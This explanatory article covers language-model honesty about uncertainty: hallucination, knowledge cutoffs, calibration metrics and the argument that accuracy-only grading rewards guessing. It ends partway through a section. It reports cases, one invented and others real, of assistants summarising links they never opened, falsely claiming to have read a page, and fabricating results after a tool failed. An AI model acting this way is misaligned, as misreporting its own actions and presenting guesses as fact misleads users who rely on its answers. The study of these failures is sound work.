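# How honestly language models express uncertainty and knowledge limits, and why repeating an error after apologising is a distinct failure

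## What it means for a language model to be honest about what it does not know

A large language model is a computer program that writes text in response to text. People use these models, through products such as ChatGPT and Claude, to look up facts, summarise documents and write code. The answers are often right, but the wrong ones are usually just as fluent. Researchers call a plausible false statement presented as fact a hallucination. If a model were honest about its limits, hallucinations would be easier to deal with, because its answers would show which claims to doubt and which questions it had no means of answering. Honesty here means that what the text claims matches what the system can back up. This definition applies whether or not a program can intend to deceive.

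### Four failures in one exchange

Suppose a user pastes a link to a local newspaper article and asks an assistant for a summary. The assistant cannot open links, but it replies that the article sets out a plan for twelve new bus routes and quotes the mayor on their cost. The user, who has the article on screen, objects that it is about a school closure. The assistant apologises, says that it has now read the page carefully, and writes a second summary that attributes the closure to flood damage, which the article does not mention.

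The answer about the bus routes was wrong, and it also showed misplaced confidence, since nothing in the wording suggested that it might be a guess. The assistant made a false claim about access or actions, first by summarising a page it had not opened and then by saying that it had read the page. The error about the flood was a repetition after apology, because the assistant had admitted an earlier error and implied that it would correct it, then made another of the same kind.

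These failures overlap in the example, but they can easily occur separately. Web addresses often contain words from the headline, so a model that guesses a summary from the address may get it right, but its claim to have read the page is still false. If the model gives a wrong summary but labels it as a guess from the address, its only failure is the wrong answer. Repeating an error after apologising takes at least two replies, and a separate argument is needed to show whether it is more than an ordinary error made twice.

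The opening of the story resembles a real case. In *Nilay Patel reports a hallucinated ChatGPT summary of his own article*, the software developer Simon Willison describes how Patel, editor of The Verge, gave ChatGPT a link to his article and received an entirely invented summary. The Verge was blocking ChatGPT's browsing feature at the time. *The Polite Liar* (2025) quotes a transcript from October 2024 in which a commercial model fabricates the current time in Tokyo, to the minute, and then apologises for the confusion. Models can also fabricate when they have tools and one of them fails. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026) found models asserting values that the failed tool had never returned.

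OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, says they should be forthright about their "knowledge, confidence, capabilities, and actions". It ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Declining to answer can itself be a violation, as when a model responds to a competition maths problem with "This question is too hard for me". OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully meet the standard.

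### How a model produces text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the sequence so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. This process does not require checking a source. It produces true and invented sentences by the same steps, so readers can infer little about a sentence's accuracy from its fluency.

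Training has two stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts the next token well across a very large amount of text. The model gets most of its factual knowledge from this stage. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for replies that people or automatic graders prefer. The model learns to hedge, apologise and say "I don't know" largely in post-training, though both stages can also teach it to guess rather than admit ignorance.

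A tool is a separate program that the model can call by writing a message addressed to it. The software runs the program and adds the output to the conversation as text. Web search is a familiar example, and it lets a model answer from a page it has just fetched instead of from its parameters. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Anthropic's standing instructions for one of its chat models, lists web search among the features a user can switch on or off. An organisation's administrator can also disable it, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. Because of these settings, the same model in the same chat interface may have web search when one user talks to it but not when another does.

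Users often misjudge what an assistant can do. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, screened 11,429 Python-related conversations with an assistant that had no web access, file uploads or ability to run code. They read 754 of them by hand, and in 450 a user's request seemed to presuppose something the assistant lacked. The assistant's replies ranged from plain refusal to what they call "fabricated compliance", and only a minority contained an explicit refusal. The conversations date from 2023 and 2024 and involve GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the rates may not carry over to current models. Users still face the same difficulty, though, because a chat window looks much the same whether or not the assistant has tools.

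### The knowledge cutoff

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The cutoff is gradual, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.6's training data runs to January 2026, but its "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which its knowledge is most extensive, is August 2025. One likely reason for the gap is that people keep writing about an event for months, so the latest events have little coverage when data collection stops.

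Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, estimated models' training cutoffs from their answers to 1,713 questions about news events. They ordered the answers by the date of the event and used an algorithm to find where scores dropped. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and again in December 2024, which suggests a partial update on top of an older base. Part of any such drop may come from refusals, because a model trained to decline questions about events after its official cutoff scores badly on them whether or not it saw the data. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after its second drop.

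Asking the model for its cutoff does not help much. Grok-4 answered well on events up to late 2024, consistent with the November 2024 cutoff stated by its developer, xAI, but when asked, it gave November 2023. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years before the drop in performance that Pęzik and colleagues measured. Both dates were too early. Developers' stated dates can also be too early, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past them.

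Developers can fill the gap with a system prompt, which is text they place before the user's first message. Willison reports that Anthropic had to state in the prompt for Claude 4.6 that Donald Trump was president and had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025, because otherwise the model would deny it. Anthropic dropped the line for Claude 4.7, whose reliable knowledge reached January 2026. A later prompt, for Claude Opus 5, describes how Anthropic suspended access to two sister models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls, and adds that Claude knows of these events "only from this notice" (Willison, 2026).

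### Why earlier text shapes the next reply

That patch works because a model normally processes the whole conversation each time it replies, and its own earlier messages are input like any other. OpenAI points out that outside developers can insert "assistant" messages that no model wrote. In long ChatGPT conversations, the software drops some of the text, and the user may not know which parts are still in the model's input.

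An apology changes the model's input but not its parameters or available tools. In the invented exchange, the assistant still could not open the link after apologising, and the false summary about buses remained in its input.

Old errors in the input seem to cause new ones. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, call this effect context pollution. In one example, a user asks for code that plots data with one method, UMAP, and later asks for code that uses another, t-SNE. When the model can see its earlier reply, it introduces a bug by carrying over a distance setting from the UMAP code. It writes correct code when that reply is removed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested the effect directly by planting errors in a model's history, and found that accuracy at the hundredth turn fell as the number of planted errors rose. Among models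 that answer without a separate reasoning phase, larger ones were no less susceptible. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) describes earlier work by Yang, who found that software agents' retries fail more often when the failed attempt is still in view.

The conversation history is still useful. When Huang and colleagues deleted everything before the current message, quality fell substantially. But replacing each of the assistant's past replies with a one-sentence summary often worked as well as keeping the full replies, or better. So a model needs the user's earlier requests, but gains less from the full text of its own answers.

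### Three limits a model might report

"I can't answer that" may mean that the model never learned the fact, that the fact may have changed since training, or that the model cannot check it. The last is an access limit, which means the model cannot do something in its current setting, such as open a link or read a missing file. The user's next step depends on which of the three reasons applies.

OpenAI's document has an example of each. An MD5 hash is a fixed string of characters that a formula computes from a piece of text. A model may recall the hash of "hello" because it appears in many programming tutorials. The hash of "gremlin" is much less common, so the approved reply is to express uncertainty and recommend a program that computes hashes. Paraguay's population changes, so quoting the 2022 census as the current figure counts as a violation, and the approved response is to search the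 web. If a photograph of a pill bottle is blurry, the approved reply is to say that the label is unreadable and ask for the name of the medicine.

The possibility that a fact has changed is perhaps the easiest of these limits to miss, because what the model learned was once true. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. It answered using older, less protective American thresholds, without indicating that they might be out of date. The European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024, after the model's cutoff. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this type of error "stale recall" and an invented answer "confabulation". Of the six models in that study, the one with the earliest cutoff made the most errors of each kind.

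A model can be wrong when it says it does not know something, as the understated cutoffs show. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) therefore compares each model's accuracy on 1,340 facts with how often it claims to know them. A model may claim to know more or less than it does.

### Putting a number on confidence

Misplaced confidence is the easiest of the four failures to measure if the model states its confidence as a number. Stated confidence is how sure a model says it is, in numbers or in words. OpenAI tells its models to use words unless someone asks for numbers, so in most experiments the model gives percentages because it was asked to.

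Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. If a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and only six are right, its accuracy is 60% and it is overconfident, with a calibration gap of 30 percentage points.

A plain average can hide errors, because overconfidence on some questions cancels underconfidence on others. Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting answers into bins of similar confidence, taking the absolute gap in each bin, and averaging the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

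ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

All ten answers fall into one bin here, so the error is 0.30. With real data, the result depends on how many bins the researcher chooses (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, *Confidence Bench*, 2026).

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It doesn't require bins, and lower scores are better. Each of the six right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the four wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.06 + 3.24 = 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.33. Nearly all of that score comes from the four confident mistakes.

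The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, so reporting one's true probability gives the best expected score. If each answer has a 60% chance of being right and the model states p every time, the expected score is 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.24. The model therefore scores worse on average if it overstates or understates its confidence.

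### Why calibration is not enough

A model that gets six of ten answers right and assigns 60% confidence to each has a calibration error of zero, but those scores can't help anyone identify the four wrong answers. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. *JUCAL* (2026) also makes it, calling the practice of giving every answer the same confidence "absurd" because it discards all information about individual cases.

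A model that gives the same confidence for every answer lacks discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Another model might say 80% on five of the ten questions and get four right, and say 40% on the other five and get two right. It is also perfectly calibrated and also gets six right, but its user can tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

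| Stated confidence on ten answers, six right | Expected calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five, 40% on five | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |

The Brier score improves down the table because, as *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) notes, it penalises poor discrimination as well as miscalibration. The standard Murphy decomposition splits the score into reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the squared calibration gap, resolution is how far accuracy varies between confidence levels, and uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy. The scores for the three rows are 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33, 0 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.24, and 0 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.20.

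*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a model's stated confidence with two other signals, one read from inside the network and one based on behavioural consensus. All three had calibration errors of about 0.04, with no reliable difference between them, yet the consensus signal had more than double the resolution of stated confidence. These pooled figures come from somewhat different questions for each signal. Wang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward for calibration. Its calibration error fell but its AUROC did not rise, because the model had only moved between a few confidence values it used often to get the average right.

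The Brier score can also mislead. Someone who guesses blindly on four-option questions and always states 25% confidence scores 0.1875, slightly better than the most useful model in the table. The guesser is wrong three times in four but scores well because those errors are easy to predict. Brier scores are therefore a fair way to compare models only on the same questions, and even then they need to be reported with accuracy.

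## Theory: why training and grading reward guessing

Most tests of language models count right answers and do not use the Brier score or ask for a confidence. Saying "I don't know" therefore scores no better than a mistake, while a guess might earn a point. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pretraining creates hallucinations and that this way of grading keeps them going. *Nature* published the final version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Three of the four authors work or worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech.

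The theorems are essentially the same in both versions. The preprint proposed a new scoring method but did not test it, while the *Nature* article includes an experiment on four models. The proposal's name also changed from "explicit confidence targets" to "open rubrics".

### Writing is harder than judging

Training text contains many false statements, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues prove that even if the training text had no errors, a model fitted to it would usually produce some.

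The proof compares writing text with a yes-or-no task that they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the items in this task come from the training text, so they are valid, and the other half are random errors. Any language model can be turned into a judge for this task, because it assigns a probability to every text. The judge accepts a text as valid if its probability is above a cutoff, which is 1 divided by the number of possible errors. Then:

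error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid texts ÷ possible errors) − δ

The judge can make a mistake by accepting a false text. If there are E possible false texts, each makes up 1/(2E) of the judging task, but the model has a probability above 1/E of writing any given one that the judge accepts. Each accepted false text therefore adds at least twice as much to the model's writing error rate as to the judge's error rate.

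The judge can also reject true texts. If 30% of the training text falls below the cutoff, and the model's probabilities match the data overall, then about 30% of what the model writes falls below it too. Most of that output must be false, because true texts below the cutoff each have a tiny probability and are few compared with the possible errors.

The last term, δ, is the gap between the share of the model's output above the cutoff and the share of the training text above it. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If it were large, the model could predict the text better by scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff up or down by the same factor, and training would make that adjustment. A small δ is a weak form of calibration that applies to the probabilities that generate the text, not to the confidence the model states.

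As an example of the bound, suppose a model must answer with a date when asked for the birthdays of people whose birthdays appear nowhere in its training text. For each person, one date is right and 364 are wrong. The model has no evidence favouring any date, so it gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date. It is correct about the random errors but wrong about every true date, so its error rate is one half. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × ½ − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the model's actual error rate of 364/365 is slightly higher.

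Models learn spelling because it follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, illustrates the difference with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no amount of training will let it work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

### Facts that appear once

A method that originated with Alan Turing, and that I. J. Good published in 1953, can be used to estimate from the training text how many birthdays are missing from it. The method estimates the "missing mass", which is the probability that the next item drawn from a source is not in the sample so far. The Good–Turing estimate is the fraction of the sample made up of items that occur exactly once. If one item is taken out of the sample, it will be missing from the rest only if it occurred once, so the share of one-off items estimates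 how often a new item will be unfamiliar.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining text occur exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The one-off facts matter because they indicate how many other birthdays are missing from the text, not because models forget whatever appears only once. In the article's supplement, they construct a model that memorises every answer in its training text and has a δ of zero. It still gets about 20% wrong, and all of its errors concern people whose birthdays do not appear in that text.

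The full theorem, which holds with probability of at least 99%, subtracts 2/364, δ, and a sampling term of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from the 20%, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the guaranteed minimum is about 18% with 100 million examples and about 8% with one million.

Putting "I don't know" into the training text does not solve the problem. The memorising model learns to abstain on each question only as often as "I don't know" follows that question in the training text. Those abstentions reflect gaps in the writers' knowledge, which may not match the model's.

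Models also hallucinate about facts that appear more than once in their training text. They rarely get country capitals wrong, which appear many times, but they are notorious for inventing references, even though books and articles are also mentioned repeatedly on web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is a poor model, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. Letter counting is a clearer example of a poor model. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The information was in the question, but models read the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

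### What a guess is worth

Post-training can remove many of these errors, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to grading.

If a right answer scores 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right. Web search does not change this, because some searches find nothing and the model must then choose between a guess and a certain zero. The assistant with the unopened newspaper link faces the same choice, because its summary might be right, while "I can't open links" would score 0 under this kind of grading.

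Kalai and colleagues checked ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and judging by its instructions, an "I don't know" could score below a fair answer containing hallucinations. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and models, so the scores can favour guessing even if nobody trains on the benchmark questions.

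Some exams for people discourage guessing by taking points off for wrong answers. Let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1, and let "I don't know" score 0. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

An answer's expected score is above zero only when p, its chance of being right, is greater than t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3 points, so an answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should abstain.

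| Threshold t | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

The preprint gives the penalty for a wrong answer at t = 0.75 as 2, which is a misprint. With a penalty of 2, answering would raise the expected score whenever confidence exceeded two-thirds. The penalty reveals less about a model's confidence than the Brier score does, because an answer shows only that confidence is above t, and only if the model follows the best strategy.

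### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties for errors are an old idea, but researchers have usually applied them after the model has answered. Without being given the penalty, a model cannot determine whether to offer an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open-rubric questions, which include the scoring rule. The question might add, for example, that "I don't know" earns 75% of the credit for a right answer. This creates the same incentive as a 3-point penalty for a wrong answer, and they think it is easier to understand.

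Open rubrics also avoid an argument over the right penalty. No single threshold suits every question, because an invented weight limit for a lift does more harm than an invented meaning for an acronym. When the threshold is hidden, a model that often abstains scores best at some settings and one that often guesses scores best at others. Stating the threshold could let one model score best at every setting, by answering only when its confidence meets the threshold.

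Kalai and colleagues want to add these rules to the popular benchmarks because separate hallucination tests have had little influence on the main rankings. An open rubric can also encourage guessing. In its prompt for *SimpleQA Verified*, a benchmark of short factual questions, Epoch AI tells models, "This is a guessing game, not a test", and says that wrong answers carry no penalty. The benchmark is therefore a fair test of what models can recall, but it cannot show whether they would decline to answer when unsure.

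### The experiment on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues designed the original SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, to grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). They wanted models to answer as many questions correctly as possible and skip those they were not confident about, but developers have often reported only the share of questions answered correctly.

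Kalai and colleagues used SimpleQA to ask whether a developer would have a reason to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know". The researchers tested the method on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in February 2026.

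In the closed-rubric condition, the models saw only the question, with no instruction about guessing or abstaining. The open-rubric prompt also stated the credit for abstaining, equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Closed, no penalty | Closed, penalty 1 | Open, no penalty | Open, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
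| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows plain accuracy, which the check lowered for every model. The share of wrong answers, which is the first column minus the second, fell from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5 and from 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check, even though it removed about two-thirds of these two models' errors.

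With an open rubric, the check helped every model at every penalty. But at zero penalty the prompt tells the model never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The small gains there come from choosing between guesses and don't measure the value of abstaining.

Stating a penalty of 1 helped even without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22. Kalai and colleagues found that, in all cases but one, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so a program that always answered "I don't know" would have scored higher.

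A second comparison, between two OpenAI models, shows how much the instruction matters. Without a stated rule, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and did not answer the other 63.2%. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it had higher accuracy despite making more than three times as many errors. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had therefore left some questions unanswered that it could get right, and plain accuracy had scored them the same as questions it could not. OpenAI published somewhat different figures for the pair in 2025, but o4-mini was again ahead on accuracy and the gap in errors was similarly large.

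### How much the theory explains

The bound on writing errors applies to models before post-training. It also assumes that users' questions resemble the training text. Kalai and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but they expect even more errors when the questions differ from that text. For one-off facts, they assume that each answer is random and unrelated to the others. This fits birthdays better than election dates, which a model could partly work out from other facts. The theorem is therefore useful for showing where errors come from, but it can't be used to predict how often a finished product will hallucinate.

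The grading argument proves that a test-taker who wants the highest accuracy should guess, but it does not show that leaderboards have made models guess more. That depends on how companies build and choose models, which the experiment does not test. Nobody trained a model with open rubrics to see whether it became more candid. GPT-5-mini is also evidence that the pressure to guess has limits, because OpenAI released it even though it declined most SimpleQA questions and scored below an older model. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

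Kalai and colleagues deny that hallucination is inevitable. Their preprint describes a program that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. By the theorem, such a program must have a large δ, because it does not reproduce the distribution of ordinary text. A pretrained model that fits its data well cannot avoid hallucination this way, but post-training can change what the model says. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

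That seems right, but the database program would be of little use as an assistant. The preprint cites theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce some valid text. Hallucination is therefore avoidable if the model may abstain as often as it needs to. The proof does not establish how often a useful assistant would have to abstain, which is an empirical question.

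### Would users accept "I don't know"?

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, accepts the proof that accuracy scores reward guessing but objects to OpenAI's remedy. He makes this argument in an essay for The Conversation, which also appeared in Live Science as *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. According to *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, a news report on the essay, he expects that users would soon give up on ChatGPT if it said "I don't know" even 30% of the time. Xing adds that working out whether to answer takes more computation than guessing, so companies that sell to consumers have little reason to pay for it.

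The objection that abstention takes too much computation partly applies to the experiment's method, which needs two answers and a judgement for every question. It is weaker against abstention in general. GPT-5-mini declined most questions without an added check, and OpenAI argues that a model needs much less computation to be calibrated than to be accurate. For example, a small model that can't understand Māori can easily decline a question in that language.

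The 30% is hypothetical, and the SimpleQA results do not show that ordinary users would see a similar figure. SimpleQA's questions were chosen to be hard for GPT-4, so a model should abstain on them more often than in everyday use. Users can also vary the threshold, asking for guesses when they want quiz ideas and for near-certainty when they are checking a drug dose.

But most people will do neither. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold, which makes closed-rubric tests closer to real use in that respect. They also concede that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstained leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...". Hedging weakens Xing's objection too, because a model can often give its best guess and label it as one. But Kalai and colleagues note that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, so withholding the answer may be safer for them.

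### Why the theory does not explain repetition after an apology

The theory explains guessing, but it does not by itself explain why a model would apologise for an error and then repeat it. The formal model covers one prompt and one response. The prompt could contain a whole conversation, including a correction and an apology, but the second answer would still be scored like any other, regardless of the broken promise.

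The incentive to guess even discourages a model from repeating the same error after a correction. Suppose a model gives 7 March as someone's birthday, and a user who knows the date says this is wrong. To maximise its accuracy, the model should now treat 7 March as almost certainly wrong and guess one of the other 364 dates. Guessing can therefore explain a new wrong date, much as it can explain the invented flood damage in the second newspaper summary, but not a repeat of 7 March or a false claim to have checked the date.

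## Experiments on stated confidence and on declining to answer

A model that guesses can still be candid if it says how likely the guess is to be right. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether proposed answers were true. Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to attach a number or a phrase such as "medium confidence" to its answers (*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, 2022). In 2023, Tian and colleagues simply asked for a probability, and found it better calibrated than an estimate from sampling the model's answers many times. Models could give informative confidence under some conditions, but later tests found that they often overstated their confidence.

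### ConfidenceBench

In July 2026, ffrench-Constant and colleagues published ConfidenceBench, a set of 200 multiple-choice questions in four categories of 50. The first author wrote all the questions by hand, and the team keeps them private to keep them out of training data. Spatial questions describe moving objects, such as a marble inside a mug that has a hole in its base when someone turns the mug upside down on a table. Mathematics questions need several exact steps, so one rounding error leads to a plausible wrong option. Word-lookup questions ask for a particular word in a well-known book. Unknowable questions ask about things a model cannot find out, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

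The researchers prompted each model for a letter from A to D and a whole number from 0 to 100, explaining that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google answered the full set three times. When a model refused or gave no usable letter, the researchers scored it as a random answer at 25%. Most refusals came on word-lookup questions, usually on copyright grounds. One volunteer took the same test with internet access and one minute per question.

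The chance baseline is the blind guesser's Brier score, 0.1875. The table covers the volunteer and six of the models. Its last column gives the score each would have had by stating their overall accuracy on every question. That score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score with flat confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
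| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview have the same score to three decimal places, but Gemini's depended more on accuracy and Claude's more on how well its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Gemini answered more questions correctly and would have scored 0.143 by stating 83% confidence on every answer. Its actual confidence improved on that by 0.040, while Claude's improved on its own constant-confidence score by 0.079, about twice as much. Gemini's expected calibration error was also higher, at 0.086 against Claude's 0.069.

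That difference in calibration error is no larger than the variation between runs, so the order of these two could easily change. Claude Opus 4.5 was almost as accurate as Opus 4.6, but its calibration error was twice as large, at 0.141.

The volunteer's score is too close to the leading models' to settle whether models or people are better calibrated, and one person is a very small sample. The volunteer's published figures are also inconsistent. Accuracy was 88% in mathematics, 92% on spatial questions, 56% on word lookup and 28% on unknowable questions, which averages 66%, not the published 70.5%.

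Five models did worse than the chance baseline, but their confidence was not necessarily useless. Claude Opus 4.1 was one of the five, and its confidence still improved on the flat score. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have done far better by stating 55% confidence on every question. It nearly always stated a confidence close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions.

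On unknowable questions, the stronger models were underconfident instead. They typically stated 25% but chose the right option far more often than one time in four. This may be partly because the prompt gives 25 as the number for a random guess. A model that lacks the fact can also guess better than chance, because four options are rarely equally plausible. For instance, some colours are more common for kiosks than others. ffrench-Constant and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the volunteer's 28% suggests any such clues were not obvious. They consider underconfidence the safer error in most uses, which seems right for questions like these.

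More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at its low reasoning setting, 0.117 at the standard one and 0.121 at the high one. Larger models beat smaller ones of the same generation, but newer models were not always better, as with Flash-Lite. Small open models may be especially prone to stating high confidence. Wang and colleagues tested three of them, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, on mathematics problems. Each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of its responses, and stated confidence clustered at the same few high values for wrong answers as for right ones.

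### Hedges compared with numbers

People usually express doubt in words, and models may express it better in words than in percentages. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared three signals of uncertainty in 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law.

The first signal was the geometric mean of the probabilities the model had assigned to the tokens in its response, so two tokens at 0.9 and 0.4 give √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The second was a number the model stated. For the third, another model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored the hedges in the response, such as "probably" and "might".

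Averaged over all 80 models, hedges outperformed the next-best signal by roughly 10% on both calibration error and AUROC. The two measures were almost unrelated for hedges, and accuracy was a poor predictor of either. Qwen3-235B in reasoning mode answered 67% of questions correctly, about 15 points below GPT-4.1, but it ranked near the top on all three signals, while GPT-4.1 was poorly calibrated.

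Within the Qwen3 family, larger models did better, although the gains levelled off, and the smallest often came close to random guessing. Post-training improved all three signals. Reasoning mode cut the share of highly overconfident predictions by more than 20%. Models separated right from wrong answers better in mathematics and the sciences than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. This is a problem for anyone who uses a model to look up facts, because users can often check a calculation but have to take a date or a legal rule on trust.

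The evidence that hedges work better than token probability is weaker than one would expect from the number of models. Small models often ignored the instructions or expressed no doubt, and the judge tended to score such responses as uncertain. Many of these responses were also wrong, so the judge's scores separated right from wrong answers without any useful hedging by the model. Token probability was also at a disadvantage because the prompt asked for brief reasoning before the answer, so the average partly reflected how predictable the reasoning was.

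Tao and colleagues checked their judge only in a small experiment. A larger one would be useful because, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models rank probability words in much the same order as people do but do not match people's calibration. A judge that treats "likely" as 90% will rate a response as overconfident when a reader would take the word to mean 70%.

### Whether the hedge matches the model's own uncertainty

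A model could also express confidence dishonestly in a way that accuracy does not reveal. Suppose it gives a different answer almost every time someone asks the same question, yet states each one as settled fact. If one answer is right by chance, a test that compares confidence with accuracy will count that answer in the model's favour.

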